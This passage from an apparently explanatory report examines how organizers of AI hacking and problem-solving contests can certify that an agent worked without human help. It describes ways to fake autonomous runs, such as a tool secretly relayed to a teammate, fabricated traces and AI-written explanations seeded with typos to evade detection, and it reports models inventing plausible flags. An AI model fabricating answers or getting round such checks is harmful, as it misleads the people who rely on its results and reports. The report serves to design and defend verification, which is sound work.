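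The difficulty of a problem also affects how strongly a correct answer suggests that the AI worked alone. Many people can solve IMO problems, including the former contestants who work at OpenAI, so a correct solution is weak evidence that nobody helped. Far fewer people could have proved a First Proof problem before the organizers unlocked their own proofs. For a problem that had been open for eighty years, there was no finished human solution to copy, but a person could still have contributed the decisive idea, and the proof would not show it.

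## How organizers can certify that an entry was autonomous

To certify autonomy, an organizer needs evidence about the run itself. The ways to get it range from a signed form, which is cheap, to a sealed network in a guarded hall, which is expensive. How much evidence is enough depends on the kind of human help the organizer wants to exclude.

### Ways to fake an autonomous run

The simplest way to fake an autonomous entry is for a person to solve the task on another computer and submit the answer through the agent's account. The scoreboard then looks the same as if the agent had solved the task.

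A person can also secretly answer the calls an agent makes to one of its tools. Suppose an agent has a tool called `search_notes`, which its makers describe as a search through a file of hacking techniques. The tool actually forwards each query to a teammate, who types back "check whether the two keys share a prime factor". The agent treats the reply as a search result and solves the task. Its trace contains only an ordinary tool call and result, with no sign that a person helped.

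Typing a hint into a running session takes less preparation. It is also the easiest kind of help to give without thinking of it as cheating, because an operator who is allowed to tell a stopped agent to continue can type a hint into the same text box.

Finally, a team can edit or fabricate the trace. This wins no points by itself, but it can hide other kinds of help. The team can delete a hint, or ask a language model to write a plausible record of a session that never took place.

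Supervising the run also can't reveal solutions that a team wrote into its prompt beforehand, as IN-CYPHER's build week may have allowed.

### Declarations and software interfaces

A signed declaration takes almost no effort. It deters people who might help their agent but would not lie about it in writing, and it gives the organizer clear grounds to withdraw an award later. It doesn't stop a determined liar, and even a sincere signer can mislead. For example, 0ca wrote that an entry was solved "without any manual intervention", although it had an interactive phase.

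Asking entrants for facts on a form works better than asking them whether the entry was autonomous. IOAI expects organizations to publish a list of tools and human-written prompts, along with how long each model took, what it cost and how much text it read and wrote. An organizer can compare those figures with logs.

Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for AI forecasting bots, has the material for such a comparison. After its fall 2025 tournament, it asked developers how they had built their bots and combined the answers with the leaderboard and logs of each bot's behavior, according to its *FutureEval forecasting bot maker survey*. Metaculus wanted to learn which designs worked, but the same method could test declarations of autonomy. Of the 39 developers who replied, 29 had won prizes. An organizer who wanted to certify results would have to make answering a condition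 of receiving a prize.

Another inexpensive measure is to accept answers only through a software interface. Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* describes three settings for MCP, the interface that AI teams used at NeuroGrid. Organizers of events on the platform can switch it off, make it optional, or choose "MCP Only", which admits only participants who use it.

The last setting stops a person from typing flags into the website, but not from giving a flag to a program that submits it. At NeuroGrid, the solves from 0ca's interactive phase presumably went through the same interface as the unattended ones. The setting requires a little programming from each team, and its main benefit is that the server records precisely when each account opened a task and submitted an answer.

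### Traces and the people who read them

CSAW's 2025 standard track had to rely on traces, the records of how teams reached their flags, as evidence. Xi and colleagues report that the files given to teams included the correct flags, for verification, so any team could have submitted a correct flag without solving the challenge.

Teams that chatted with a model had to submit the full conversation. Teams with autonomous agents had to submit untampered traces and all their code, and hybrid teams had to submit both. Reviewers checked whether each flag followed from the recorded steps. Teams got no points for a task if the record was missing or gave the right flag without showing how it was found.

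The organizers identified eight invalid submissions, two in 2024 and six in 2025. One was for "obligatory-rsa", a task with two encryption keys that shared a prime factor. The team's script found the shared factor, used it to break both keys and confirmed that the result was correct. But its last line printed a flag hardcoded in the script instead of decrypting the message. Reviewers could not tell whether the flag came from an earlier calculation or from a published solution.

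Xi and colleagues were right to exclude the submission, because it lacked the step that should have produced the flag. The team may well have been able to finish honestly. This was the easiest task in the track, with valid solves from 18 of 22 teams, and the typed-in flag could have come from an earlier run that recovered it.

Reading a trace can reveal hints typed in mid-run, such as the one in CSAW's "lost pyramid" case. A reviewer who also has the server log can catch a person who submitted through the agent's account, because the log will contain a submission that the trace does not. But checking whether the steps fit together only tests whether the record is coherent, so a careful forgery will pass, as will a trace in which a person supplied the answers that a tool appeared to return.

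IOAI's *AI Model Track* requires an organization that wants a medal to submit timestamped model inputs and outputs, the definition of every tool, each tool's inputs and outputs, and any system prompts written by people. These records make outside help harder to hide, and a reviewer could use the tool definitions to repeat some of the calls. If `search_notes` returned a useful tip during the contest but the file it was meant to search doesn't contain that tip, the team would need to explain where it came from.

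IOAI also makes hints easier to recognize by fixing what an operator may type. It supplies a short starting prompt and a "continuation" prompt for when the agent stops by itself. The operator can still encourage the agent, but only with these prompts, so any other human message in the trace is a violation.

The timetable is a weakness. Organizations have 48 hours after seeing their scores to decide whether to seek verification. Those that seek it submit their traces over the following few weeks, and may remove details such as the internet addresses of their machines. A dishonest team would have plenty of time to remove other details too.

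An organization that prefers not to submit traces can appear on the leaderboard under a pseudonym, but it receives no medal. It cannot withdraw once it has competed. This partly addresses Terence Tao's worry about teams that do badly and disappear, because readers can see how many entries there were.

Traces are slow and difficult to check. IOAI allows its jury up to four weeks, and Dreadnode's audit found that AI reviewers can miss signs of cheating in long traces. Companies also consider the contents trade secrets, so IOAI keeps the traces confidential and shows them only to the jury members assigned to verify them. This restriction matters because the jury can include a representative of every competing organization. However, confidentiality also prevents outsiders from repeating the check, so the public has to trust the jury's conclusion.

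### Records that the team does not control

An edited trace is easier to catch if someone else has a copy of the original. When an agent uses a commercial model, every request goes through the model provider's servers. With the team's consent and the provider's cooperation, an organizer could compare the provider's logs with the submitted trace. A hint deleted from the trace would still appear in the logs, and an invented session would have no matching requests.

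This comparison doesn't detect a person answering the system's tool calls, because the provider receives the person's reply as a tool result. It also misses requests made through a second account and any model the team runs on its own hardware. The logs aren't independent if the provider is also the entrant, as Google and OpenAI were at the programming contest in Baku.

Organizers can get a similar record without involving the provider by placing a relay between the agents and the models. HalCTF, the AI-only contest at DEF CON 34, and AgentCTF, a contest run by a research center at the University of California, Berkeley, both route every model request through such a relay. Whoever operates the relay can log each request as it happens. An organizer could require a relay even when teams run agents on their own machines. This would provide an independent record for far less money than hosting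 the agents.

The organizer may also want proof that the agent a team hands over afterwards is the one that existed at the start. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, can provide it. This is a short string calculated from a file. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The procedure would be as follows:

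1. Before the start, the team packages everything it controls, including code, prompts, settings and tool definitions, and calculates the fingerprint.
2. The team sends only the fingerprint to the organizer, who records the time.
3. After the event, the team hands over the package.
4. The organizer recalculates the fingerprint. If it matches, nobody has changed the package since the start.

First Proof did something similar by posting its mathematicians' proofs in encrypted form before inviting AI systems to prove the same results. The procedure takes a competing team a few minutes and keeps its code secret until after the event.

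A matching fingerprint rules out improving the agent during the event and presenting the new version as the old one. It doesn't cover anything that enters from outside while the agent runs, including replies from a remote tool. It also doesn't cover a commercial model that the provider updates without changing its name. A team could register one agent and run another, so the fingerprint is most useful alongside a replay.

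The same technique can protect traces. Every few minutes, the agent's software can send the organizer a fingerprint of the trace so far. If someone later deletes a hint from the third hour, the trace will no longer match the fingerprints. A person could still falsify the record during the run, but would have to do it in real time. At IOAI, fingerprints sent at the end of each six-hour session would expose any edits made in the following weeks. Redacting part of a trace also changes its fingerprint, so organizations would need to fingerprint each step separately to be able to hide one step and keep the others verifiable.

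### What failed and successful replays show

Organizers can check for cheating with a replay, in which they run the same agent on the same task again to see whether it reproduces its result. An agent that solved the task autonomously can still fail the replay, because language models don't behave identically every time.

Suppose an agent solves a task in 30% of independent attempts. It has a 70% chance of failing a single replay and about a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of failing five in a row.

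| Honest agent's chance of solving the task in one attempt | Chance that it fails five replays in a row | Replays needed to bring that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 44 |
| 30% | 17% | 13 |
| 50% | 3% | 7 |
| 80% | 0.03% | 3 |

How suspicious an organizer should be after five failed replays also depends on how common cheating is. Suppose that a person secretly supplied the answer in one of every 20 solves, always on tasks the agent could never solve alone, and that honest agents solve each task in 30% of attempts. Among 1,000 solves, 50 are fake, and all 50 fail all five replays. About 160 of the 950 honest solves also fail all five. An organizer who disqualified every solve that failed five replays would be wrong about three-quarters of the time.

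Replaying 12 tasks once each can give much better evidence than replaying one task five times, provided the replays are independent. Suppose an entry solved 12 tasks, and an autonomous agent would have a 30% chance of solving each one again. In one replay of each task, the agent should solve between three and four on average. The chance that it solves none is 0.7¹², or 1.4%.

The organizer should still expect the score to fall in a replay. An agent that attempts 40 tasks with a 30% chance on each will solve 12 on average, but not necessarily the same 12 each time. If the organizer replays only the 12 it solved, it will solve 3.6 of them on average, and an honest entry will appear to have lost 70% of its score. The replay also has to allow as many attempts as the original run did. If an agent first succeeded on its ninth submission, failing on a single replay attempt doesn't show that the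 result can't be reproduced.

A successful replay shows that the agent can solve the task, but not that it did so alone during the event. An impatient operator may have given it a hint it didn't need. This hardly matters to someone who wants to know what the agent can do, but it does matter to someone awarding a prize for an autonomous run.

Solutions also appear online after an event, so the organizer has to block access to them during the replay or run the replay before they are posted. A replay cannot detect an answer that someone wrote into the agent. The script with the typed-in flag at CSAW would print the same flag every time, so it would pass more reliably than an agent that solves the challenge itself.

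AgentCTF addresses this problem with hidden tasks. According to Berkeley RDI Center's *AgentCTF × AgentXploit*, teams built agents that exploit publicly disclosed flaws in AI and web software, tested the agents on ten published tasks and submitted them by 20 March 2026. The organizers then replayed the full runs and scored the agents on ten hidden tasks. Each agent had 15 minutes and $10 of model credit per task, so a run on all 20 tasks cost at most $200 in credit, and five runs would cost at most $1,000 per team.

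The center published each team's average over all 20 tasks and over the ten public ones. The average on the hidden tasks follows from these two figures:

| Team | All 20 tasks | Ten public tasks | Ten hidden tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberForge | 4.35 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Lyraix AI | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| DeoGaze | 4.0 | 4.9 | 3.1 |
| SafeAI | 3.65 | 3.8 | 3.5 |
| Hestia | 3.6 | 4.5 | 2.7 |

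DeoGaze had the best public score of the five but came fourth on the hidden tasks. Lyraix AI scored the same on both halves and had the best hidden score. The drops in other entries' scores are what one would expect if people had adapted their agents to the tasks they could read, though ten tasks is a small sample and the hidden ones may have been harder for some designs. Adapting an agent to practice tasks is legitimate, but a score on those tasks is weaker evidence of what the agent can do by itself. The hidden tasks are also based on flaws that were already public, so the models may have known some of them from training.

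IOAI's rules and FAQ disagree about whether the jury must reproduce a result before awarding a medal. Under the rules, IOAI ranks every entry but gives awards only to open-weight or publicly accessible models whose results the jury can independently reproduce. Private models get a percentile score for reference. The FAQ describes verification by confidential traces and does not exclude private models from medals. A medal might therefore mean that the jury reproduced the result, or only that it read the entrant's records. The jury's report was due under the rules about six weeks after the August contest, but none was readily available by early December 2026.

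### Running the agents for the teams

In organizer-run execution, teams hand over their agents and the organizer runs them on machines the teams can't reach. Nobody can type a hint into the session or submit an answer from another computer, and the organizer records the trace. This makes most of the earlier checks unnecessary.

At HalCTF, teams upload their agent as a container of up to 1.5 gigabytes, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. AI Village runs it in a sandbox without direct access to the network. The agent can communicate only with a local relay, which forwards its requests to the shared models, the targets and the flag checker, so a tool like `search_notes` cannot reach a teammate outside the sandbox.

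People can still help between runs. AI Village requires a new container build for each run, and its leaderboard shows results throughout the event. If a team can learn from the first run what a task looks like, someone can work out the solution and put it into the next container. The second run would then rely on a human's solution, even though nobody touched it after launch. An organizer can prevent this by counting only the first run on each task or by keeping the tasks secret between runs.

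A competition based on the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) took the second approach. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues) reports that 46 teams made 731 submissions over a month. Each submission consisted of a model and a script, which the organizers ran without internet access. The task was to figure out how an unfamiliar language works from a few examples. Members of the olympiad uploaded the problems themselves, and neither the organizers nor the teams saw them.

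Each team submitted about 16 times on average and could revise its entry at any time. Each submission received a score on some of the questions, so the teams learned which changes helped. But the problems were kept secret, so the teams could not give hints about them, and most of the human work during the month was ordinary design. The final ranking also used questions on which the teams had received no scores, which limited the benefit of tuning an entry to the feedback.

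"No internet access" needs a precise definition. Organizers may want to let agents install software during the run, but anyone can upload a package to a public software library. If the sandbox can download from such a library, a teammate could upload a package containing a hint and have the agent install it. Organizers can prevent this by providing a fixed copy of the approved packages instead.

Having the organizer run the entries also shifts trust and responsibility to the organizer. A crash caused by the organizer's machines can ruin an honest entry, and the team cannot log in to repair it. Teams have to reveal their code to the organizer. The organizer needs staff, hardware and a budget for model requests, or has to set limits low enough to afford them.

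### Physical isolation in 2016

DARPA went further at the Cyber Grand Challenge, its all-machine tournament of August 2016. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes seven racks of computers competing in a Las Vegas ballroom, with no human operators allowed to guide them. For nearly ten hours, on an isolated network, the systems had to find flaws in programs they had never analyzed before, attack their opponents and repair their own software without breaking it. ForAllSecure's system, Mayhem, won the $2 million first prize.

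Physical isolation prevents help over a network even if the software is misconfigured. People in the hall can see that nobody is at a keyboard. An entry could still receive help from someone with access to the machines, such as a member of the organizer's staff, or use knowledge that its builders installed beforehand. Since the programs were new, nobody could have installed solutions to them unless the organizers had leaked them.

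DARPA could isolate whole systems because each one fit in the hall. The systems used conventional program analysis, so none had to send requests to a language model in a remote data center. An organizer could do the same today with open-weight models on local hardware. The organizer could include a leading proprietary model only if its developer installed it on machines the organizer controlled, and few developers are likely to let their most valuable software leave their own facilities.

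### Private models and large budgets

The main objection to the strictest methods, in which the organizer runs every entry, is that the evidence they produce, however reliable, may cover only weaker agents. Developers won't upload unreleased models to a stranger's server, and organizers can't pay for the computing that the strongest systems use.

In the linguistics competition, two entries built to run under hardware and time limits scored far below a model tested without them. Each submission had one NVIDIA T4, a modest graphics processor, for 30 minutes. The winner used the same model as the organizers' best baseline and more than doubled the baseline's score. But the olympiad's jury graded two entries by the students' criteria, and both would have ranked in the bottom 5% of contestants. Sánchez and colleagues also tested existing models without these limits. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 79.5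 points from the jury, above the gold-medal threshold of 70, and would have placed fourth among 255 contestants.

The limits also affected which methods worked. Asking a model to reason step by step lowered the competition entries' scores by 1.6 points on average, because the reasoning used up the 30 minutes and made the answer hard to find in the text. This result probably doesn't generalize to models with more time.

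But this happened because the processor was small, not because the organizers ran the entries. Sánchez and colleagues chose the limits to encourage open research, and they also ran Claude Opus 4.8 themselves. AgentCTF likewise let teams choose commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which the agents reached through the organizers' relay. Organizers can therefore run an agent without possessing its model, as long as anyone can pay to use that model.

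Unreleased models are harder to include. Their developer could offer the organizer a private connection, but a person could then secretly help through the model, just as one could through a tool. Someone at the company could add a hint to the prompt before it reached the model, and the organizer would receive only the improved answer. A public service makes such interference less likely, because the organizer can send requests from an ordinary account that the company has no reason to recognize.

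Organizers could instead send an observer to the developer, much as the IMO has invigilators for its students. The observer could watch the operators, check the fingerprint before the start and copy the logs at the end. This would require travel, a confidentiality agreement and an observer with enough expertise to know which connections to examine. It would provide weaker evidence of autonomy than having the organizers run the system, but much stronger evidence than a declaration.

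Hardware attestation might eventually replace some of the observer's work. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement identifying it, using a key built into the chip. A remote organizer could check the signature and compare the program with a registered fingerprint, without seeing the code. But the signature doesn't show where the program's input comes from. Someone could still send hints to a registered program that accepts outside messages, so the organizer would also have to inspect or restrict its connections.

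Whether to allow large budgets depends partly on what the event should measure. In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* (2026), the security company OtterSec complains that AI has made CTFs "pay-to-win" and commits $100,000 to new ideas for keeping them competitive. From that point of view, a common spending limit is an advantage of organizer-run execution, because it prevents a team from buying a higher rank.

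Measuring the most that AI can do also requires expensive entries. According to Shapira, one such entry, an agent from Veria Labs, won BSidesSF CTF 2026 and solved all 52 tasks. It ran several models on each task in separate containers while a coordinator passed useful findings between them. A limit of $10 and 15 minutes might have ruled out this design.

Organizers can raise the limit on computing costs if someone pays. In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge of 2025, a successor to the 2016 contest, computing cost an average of about $152 per task, 15 times AgentCTF's limit. Commercial entrants could pay for their own computing through the organizer's account. IOAI already charges organizations €25,000 for each additional model, even though they run the models on their own hardware.

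None of these replies gives the organizer control over every private system. Organizers can sensibly admit entries from the remaining systems and report how much less of their process was checked. IOAI's rules promise a simple version of this, a ranking that indicates which entries' processes the jury verified.

### A label for each result

A single "verified" mark would hide the difference between reading a trace and running the agent. An organizer could instead print one of six grades:

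| Grade | What the organizer has checked | Human help that could go unnoticed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | The flag, proof or program is correct | Any | Google at the 2025 IMO |
| Declared | The team has given a written account of what people did | Anything the team left out | OpenAI on First Proof |
| Traced | A reviewer has followed the answer through a complete trace | A person behind a tool, or anything removed by a skilled edit | CSAW's valid submissions |
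| Cross-checked | The trace also matches the server log, independent records of model requests and fingerprints sent before and during the run | A person behind a remote tool | A contest with a compulsory relay |
| Organizer-run | The organizer ran the agent out of the team's reach, and the team had not seen the task | A hint added inside a private model service | AgentCTF's hidden tasks |
| Isolated | The organizer also kept the model and the network under physical control | Help from the organizer's own staff | Cyber Grand Challenge |

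The grade describes the evidence, not the amount of human help, so a run with three human hints can be graded Traced and a run with none can be graded Declared. The label must therefore also list what people did, in enough detail to distinguish a restart from a suggestion.

Organizers should report replays on a separate line, because a replay tests whether the agent can repeat a result, not whether it originally worked alone. They should give the number of successes and attempts, such as "two of five", rather than just "reproduced", and state whether the agent had internet access.

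Each solve needs its own grade, since the evidence can vary within an entry. A reviewer could assess 28 of BoxPwnr's 30 listed solves at NeuroGrid for the Traced grade, while the two without a trace would remain Declared. For a hypothetical entry with 16 solves, the full label might read:

> Of the 16 solves, 11 were Cross-checked, 3 were Traced and 2 were Declared. The human actions were one restart after a crash and four fixed continuation prompts. In a replay without internet, the system solved 8 of 11 tasks, with one attempt at each. Model fees were $310.

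## Whether the human field is human

A label of this kind covers one AI entry, but the entry's rank also depends on the other teams. The rank shows how the AI compares with people only if the other competitors are people doing the work themselves. At most online events nobody checks how teams got their answers, and by the spring of 2026 many CTF teams were running their own agents.

### The AI ban at RITSEC CTF

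RITSEC, a student security club at the Rochester Institute of Technology, ran its annual CTF online from 3 to 5 April 2026, with 36 tasks and about 800 teams. After the DiceCTF qualifier a few weeks earlier, many players were convinced that nobody could place well without letting AI solve tasks. RITSEC decided to ban this and enforce the ban strictly.

The rule prohibited using AI "to autonomously solve challenges". The organizers meant that a player could ask Claude to explain a type of web attack, but could not give a model a task's files or anything derived from them. The written rule was looser, because a player who gave a file to a chatbot and then worked through the problem with it might not have considered this autonomous.

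The organizers relied on three signals.

**Implausibly fast solves.** The challenges lead, who wrote 12 of the tasks, designed several to take a competent person 20 to 30 minutes and a language model almost no time. One contained a working computer processor written in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The solver had to notice that the logic was in the CSS, recognize the type of processor, extract the program it was running, and work out what that program did. No step was especially hard, but many teams seemed to finish all four in ten minutes, which even a very good player was unlikely to do.

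Another task calculated each character of the flag from a tower of exponents, keeping only the remainder after division by 256. The full numbers quickly become too large for any computer to store, but the remainders of successive powers repeat. For powers of 3, they repeat every 64 steps, so the solver needs only the exponent's remainder after division by 64. A person usually takes a while to see this shortcut.

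The organizers asked suspiciously fast teams to explain their solutions. Teams that had done the work answered eagerly and often had opinions about the task. But most of the teams they asked sent neatly formatted documents and scripts that looked machine-written.

A language model that knows the flag format but can't solve the task sometimes makes up a flag that fits the theme. Players who submit such a flag without reading it reveal that they used a model. The organizers disqualified teams for this immediately and heard their side only on appeal. Invented flags accounted for most of the disqualifications.

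The challenges lead says the organizers chose not to hide instructions in the tasks to mislead AI, because competent agents now ignore them. However, *CTFs and AI* lists RITSEC 2026 as an event that used a hidden instruction.

### Over 100 disqualified teams

The organizers disqualified a little over 100 teams, including 28 of the 36 entrants then ranked in CTFtime's worldwide top 50.

These figures don't show how common AI use was across the event. During the contest, the challenges lead reviewed the top 15 to 20 teams every few hours. After the close, the review covered roughly the top 50 teams, along with the ten best academic teams and the five best from the institute. The organizers therefore checked the teams most likely to have used AI and barely checked the rest. The challenges lead is confident that a complete review would have caught many more cases of AI use.

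The final scoreboard supports this suspicion. CTFtime (2026) lists 663 teams, and at least four have names beginning with "codex", the name of OpenAI's coding agent. They placed between 178th and 252nd, well below the teams the organizers reviewed. Two of the names end in ten-digit numbers. If these are read as Unix time (seconds since the start of 1970), both fall in the early hours of 5 April, during the event. A script or an agent may have generated these names when it registered, although a person could also have chosen them as a joke.

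### The risk of accusing honest teams

About twenty teams appealed, and one, WombatWarfare, succeeded. It is fourth in the final table, a place it would have lost if the error had not been corrected.

One successful appeal in twenty doesn't show how often the organizers were wrong. They ruled on appeals against their own decisions, some innocent teams may not have appealed, and guilty teams had little to lose by appealing. The signals themselves give a better idea of the risk.

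Solving tasks quickly is weak evidence that a strong player used AI. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the former top competitor who wrote *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) took two hours to solve every task in a 48-hour solo contest. RITSEC's organizers were right not to disqualify anyone for speed alone.

The written explanations carry more risk of error. RITSEC prohibited using AI to solve tasks, not to describe solutions. A player with limited English who solved a task by hand and asked a chatbot to tidy up the explanation would have broken no rule, but could have looked guilty. The organizers disqualified teams for blatantly AI-written explanations. They also treated status messages beginning with "[+]" as a sign that a script was AI-written, although human hackers have used that convention for years and the models presumably learned it from them. A short live conversation about the solution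 would be a fairer test, because a player who did the work can answer follow-up questions.

An invented flag is the best of the three signals, since a person working through a task would rarely produce one. But people do guess flags, as some players may have done with the Disney songs at picoCTF.

Disqualifying a team can punish members who did nothing wrong, even when the accusation of cheating is correct. Some of the disqualified teams told RITSEC that most of their members had followed the rules, while a few had cheated and lied to their teammates about it. BYUCTF's organizers traced most of their bans to a single team member.

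The challenges lead doubts that the methods will last and is not sure they will still work in six months. A team can already avoid all three signals by waiting before it submits, checking each flag against the model's work, and having someone learn the solution well enough to explain it. *CTFs and AI* adds that a team can tell a model to include typos in its explanation.

Detection also removes careless AI users first. The eight top-50 teams that survived the review may all have played without AI, or some may have hidden their AI use well. A researcher who treats the cleaned scoreboard as human is assuming the organizers caught nearly everyone.

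### AI developers on the scoreboard

According to the challenges lead, two of the banned entries came from AI companies. Anthropic staff ran a team called jeanclaude, and a group from Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer, competed as polap/molpha. The challenges lead qualifies this claim with "as far as I can tell." Z.ai's group identified itself when it asked the organizers to lift the ban. The challenges lead doesn't explain how the organizers identified Anthropic's team, but someone at Anthropic reportedly acknowledged the complaint and said the company was adding guardrails to prevent a repeat. The challenges lead welcomed this as the right response.

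No statement about RITSEC from either company was readily available by early December 2026, so the account comes from one side, although both companies' reported replies support it.

Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) had already reported that the company was "quietly entering" Claude in contests designed mainly for people, partly to obtain "meaningful baselines" by competing as a "legitimate entrant". At least one of the seven contests, AI vs. Humans, had invited AI teams, and the company thanks the organizers of most of the others. But RITSEC's rules did not allow Claude to enter, so it was not a legitimate entrant there.

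The challenges lead objected to AI companies submitting flags and taking a place on the scoreboard against people, but not to their testing models on the tasks privately, even while the event was running. A company that wants a comparison can run its agent on the same tasks in the same hours and calculate where it would have placed, as Tang and colleagues did at their campus CTF.

Companies can also enter openly. A publicly announced "AI hacker" placed 18th in the general division of the 2026 finals of CODEGATE, a hacking contest in Seoul, according to *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직* (유, 2026), an article on the South Korean news site Newsway. *swarnam at wrccdc regionals* describes how Anthropic fielded a declared AI team in a regional round of the collegiate defense contest. The company also planned to give each student team $100 in Claude tokens. Everyone could see which team was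 the AI, but the students were then no longer an unaided comparison group.

### How hidden AI changes the comparison

An undisclosed AI entry harms competitors even if it wins no prize. It pushes every team below it down one place and, at events where solves lower a task's value, reduces other teams' scores. If an event fills its finals from the top of the scoreboard, the entry can keep a team from qualifying. RITSEC's prizes were for students at American universities, so a company would probably not have taken one, but the places above the student teams also count toward CTFtime's world ranking.

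If someone later uses the scoreboard as a human baseline, hidden AI entries can distort the result in either direction. Suppose a researcher's agent finishes 40th of 200, ahead of 160 of the other 199 teams. The researcher reports that it beat 80% of human teams, but 30 of those 199 teams were secretly AI.

| Where the 30 hidden AI entries finished | Human teams above the agent | Human teams below it | Share of human teams it beat |
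|---|---|---|---|
| All above the agent | 9 | 160 | 95% |
| All below the agent | 39 | 130 | 77% |

The researcher can't correct the figure without knowing which teams to remove. If some of the hidden entries use the same model as the agent, part of the comparison is between the model and itself.

Human teams that use AI make people look better than they are, so an agent's relative performance looks worse. This especially affects comparisons over time, because an agent's rank may not rise as it improves if the rest of the field adopts similar agents. AI use also distorts solve times, which Petrov and Volkov used to measure how hard each task was. If participants now finish a task in 20 minutes that once took an hour, the same calculation will count an agent's success as solving a 20-minute task, although the task hasn't changed.

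Researchers were already using open scoreboards to compare AI systems with humans in 2025. Reworr and colleagues report that GPT-5 outperformed about 90% of "human teams" at CorCTF, where it placed 49th of 474, and at snakeCTF, where it placed 43rd of 518. They counted every other active team as human. At ASIS CTF, the team directly below GPT-5 was thehackerscrew, one of the best in the world. In *The CTF scene is dead*, a former member of that team recalls that after GPT-4 appeared, players could paste a cryptography task into ChatGPT and have the solution ten minutes later, and that they "did not think too much of it" at the time. This is a good reason not to assume that the teams ranked near GPT-5 worked without AI, though it doesn't show what any team did at ASIS.

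### Voluntary divisions, on-site bans and open use

Organizers have tried several policies, which produce very different comparison groups.

| Event in 2026 | Rule on AI | How organizers enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| KalmarCTF | Allowed, with a separate scoreboard for teams that declare low use | Teams police themselves; no prizes on the separate scoreboard |
| UMassCTF | Agents allowed in one division and forbidden in the other | Honor system; no prizes in the division without agents |
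| HFCTF | Separate AI and No-AI contests on site | Organizers question suspicious teams |
| LakeCTF final | No generative AI, on site | Trust |

KalmarCTF, which ran a week before RITSEC, had a low-AI scoreboard. Teams on it competed only for pride, so they had little reason to lie about their methods. Several players praised the arrangement in their CTFtime ratings, though people who leave comments are not a representative sample. The low-AI teams are a useful comparison group, but they may still have used some AI, and teams that volunteer for such a scoreboard may differ from the rest in skill.

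UMassCTF (2026) had a second division, called "Old Fashioned", that encouraged players to use chatbots for asking questions, writing scripts and finding bugs. The division banned only agents that take a task and return the flag without meaningful human involvement. Its scoreboard therefore shows what people can do with a chatbot's help. Teams in this division could also submit their flags in the regular division to earn CTFtime points, so the regular scoreboard mixed agents with teams that had agreed not to use them.

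LakeCTF, run by students and staff at the Swiss university EPFL, adopted the strictest rule, which prohibits even a code editor's automatic suggestions and exempts only machine translation. EPFL (2026) reports that 80 participants in ten teams spent eight hours on about 20 tasks in the on-site final, including fishing a plastic duck out of a paddling pool with a piece of string. Players reacted more positively to the ban than the organizers had expected.

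However, LakeCTF says it "won't" enforce the ban. Players bring their own computers, which could run a model without an internet connection, and the organizers prefer to trust the players. Being in the same room as the organizers probably discourages cheating, and a ten-team final is small enough for people to notice it. But the finalists are the ten best teams from a qualifier, so their results reflect the ability of elite players rather than typical competitors.

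HFCTF, the contest at the Canadian security conference Hackfest, combined separate scoreboards with some policing. It had just under 250 attendees and 139 tasks. Its team lead, dax (2026), reports in *A Look Back on HFCTF 2026 and Where Are We Headed* that twice as many players signed up for the No-AI contest as for the AI one. The organizers had to act as the "AI police", and although they rarely needed to step in, some task writers were uncomfortable questioning teams. Players complained that they didn't know what counted as giving parts of a task to an AI tool, an ambiguity much like the one at RITSEC. Both contests used the same tasks because writing a second set would have overburdened the volunteers, and this also makes the two groups' results comparable.

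Other events permit AI, sometimes reluctantly. THEM?!CTF announced on CTFtime that it did not forbid AI "since it cannot be reliably proven", but threatened to ban teams for "slopping", players' slang for letting AI do the work. Macaulay and colleagues report that the top team at Insomni'hack used AI to solve 27 of 30 tasks. They argue that an organizer without a policy has in effect chosen one, because the teams that do whatever raises their score will win.

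Asking players afterwards doesn't settle how much AI they used. In a survey after Ph0wn 2026, only about 10% said they didn't use AI. *CTFs and AI*, written by an organizer, reports that players often say in public that they hate AI or ask it only side questions, while many of their screens show intensive use. It attributes this to self-deception more than lying, since people like to believe they did the hard part. If that is right, a survey would undercount AI use even when everyone answers sincerely.

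### Hack The Box's figures for 2024 to 2026

Hack The Box has published three years of results from its annual contest for corporate security teams, now called the Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* (2026) gives these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time of a solve, in hours after the start | 26.1 | 16.3 | 13.8 |
| Teams that solved every task | 2 | 3 | 15 |

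The median solve came 47% earlier in 2026 than in 2024. Hack The Box says the data can't isolate AI or any other factor as the cause, because the number and mix of tasks changed, as did the competitors, their preparation and their tools. The company also describes the mix of difficulty as "comparable", which is not entirely consistent with saying that the mix of tasks changed.

The median solve time can fall even if nobody gets faster. Suppose one team solves three tasks, at hours 10, 20 and 30, so the median is hour 20. The next year it does the same, but a weaker team joins and solves two easy tasks, at hours 2 and 5. The median of the five solves is now hour 10. Adding easy tasks would have a similar effect. The median measures how far into the event solves happened, not how long anyone worked on a task.

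The timing also makes it harder to explain the fall by agents alone. About 80% of the fall came between 2024 and 2025, but Macaulay and colleagues report that players noticed a jump in AI's ability at CTFs in January and February 2026. The increase in teams that solved everything, from three in 2025 to 15 in 2026, fits that date better. Chatbots may have sped up the easier work before agents could finish the hardest tasks, but an easier set of tasks in 2026 could also explain why more teams solved everything.

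Hack The Box calls AI "a leading accelerator", mainly because of the AI teams' advantage over NeuroGrid's human-only track. NeuroGrid was a different event with different competitors, so that advantage shows that AI could have caused the change, but not how much of it AI caused.

The company's labels for agents help only a little in separating human work from AI work. In 2026, teams registered 93 accounts as agents, and 46 of them were active. These accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and submitted 4.2% of the flags. A person who solved a task with a chatbot in another window and submitted the flag from an ordinary account counted as human, so 4.2% is a rough minimum for AI's contribution. Agent accounts were also concentrated among the leading teams, which are the ones people most want to compare an AI with. They appeared in 33 of the top 100 teams and 17 of the top 25.

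### Can an open event still supply a human baseline?

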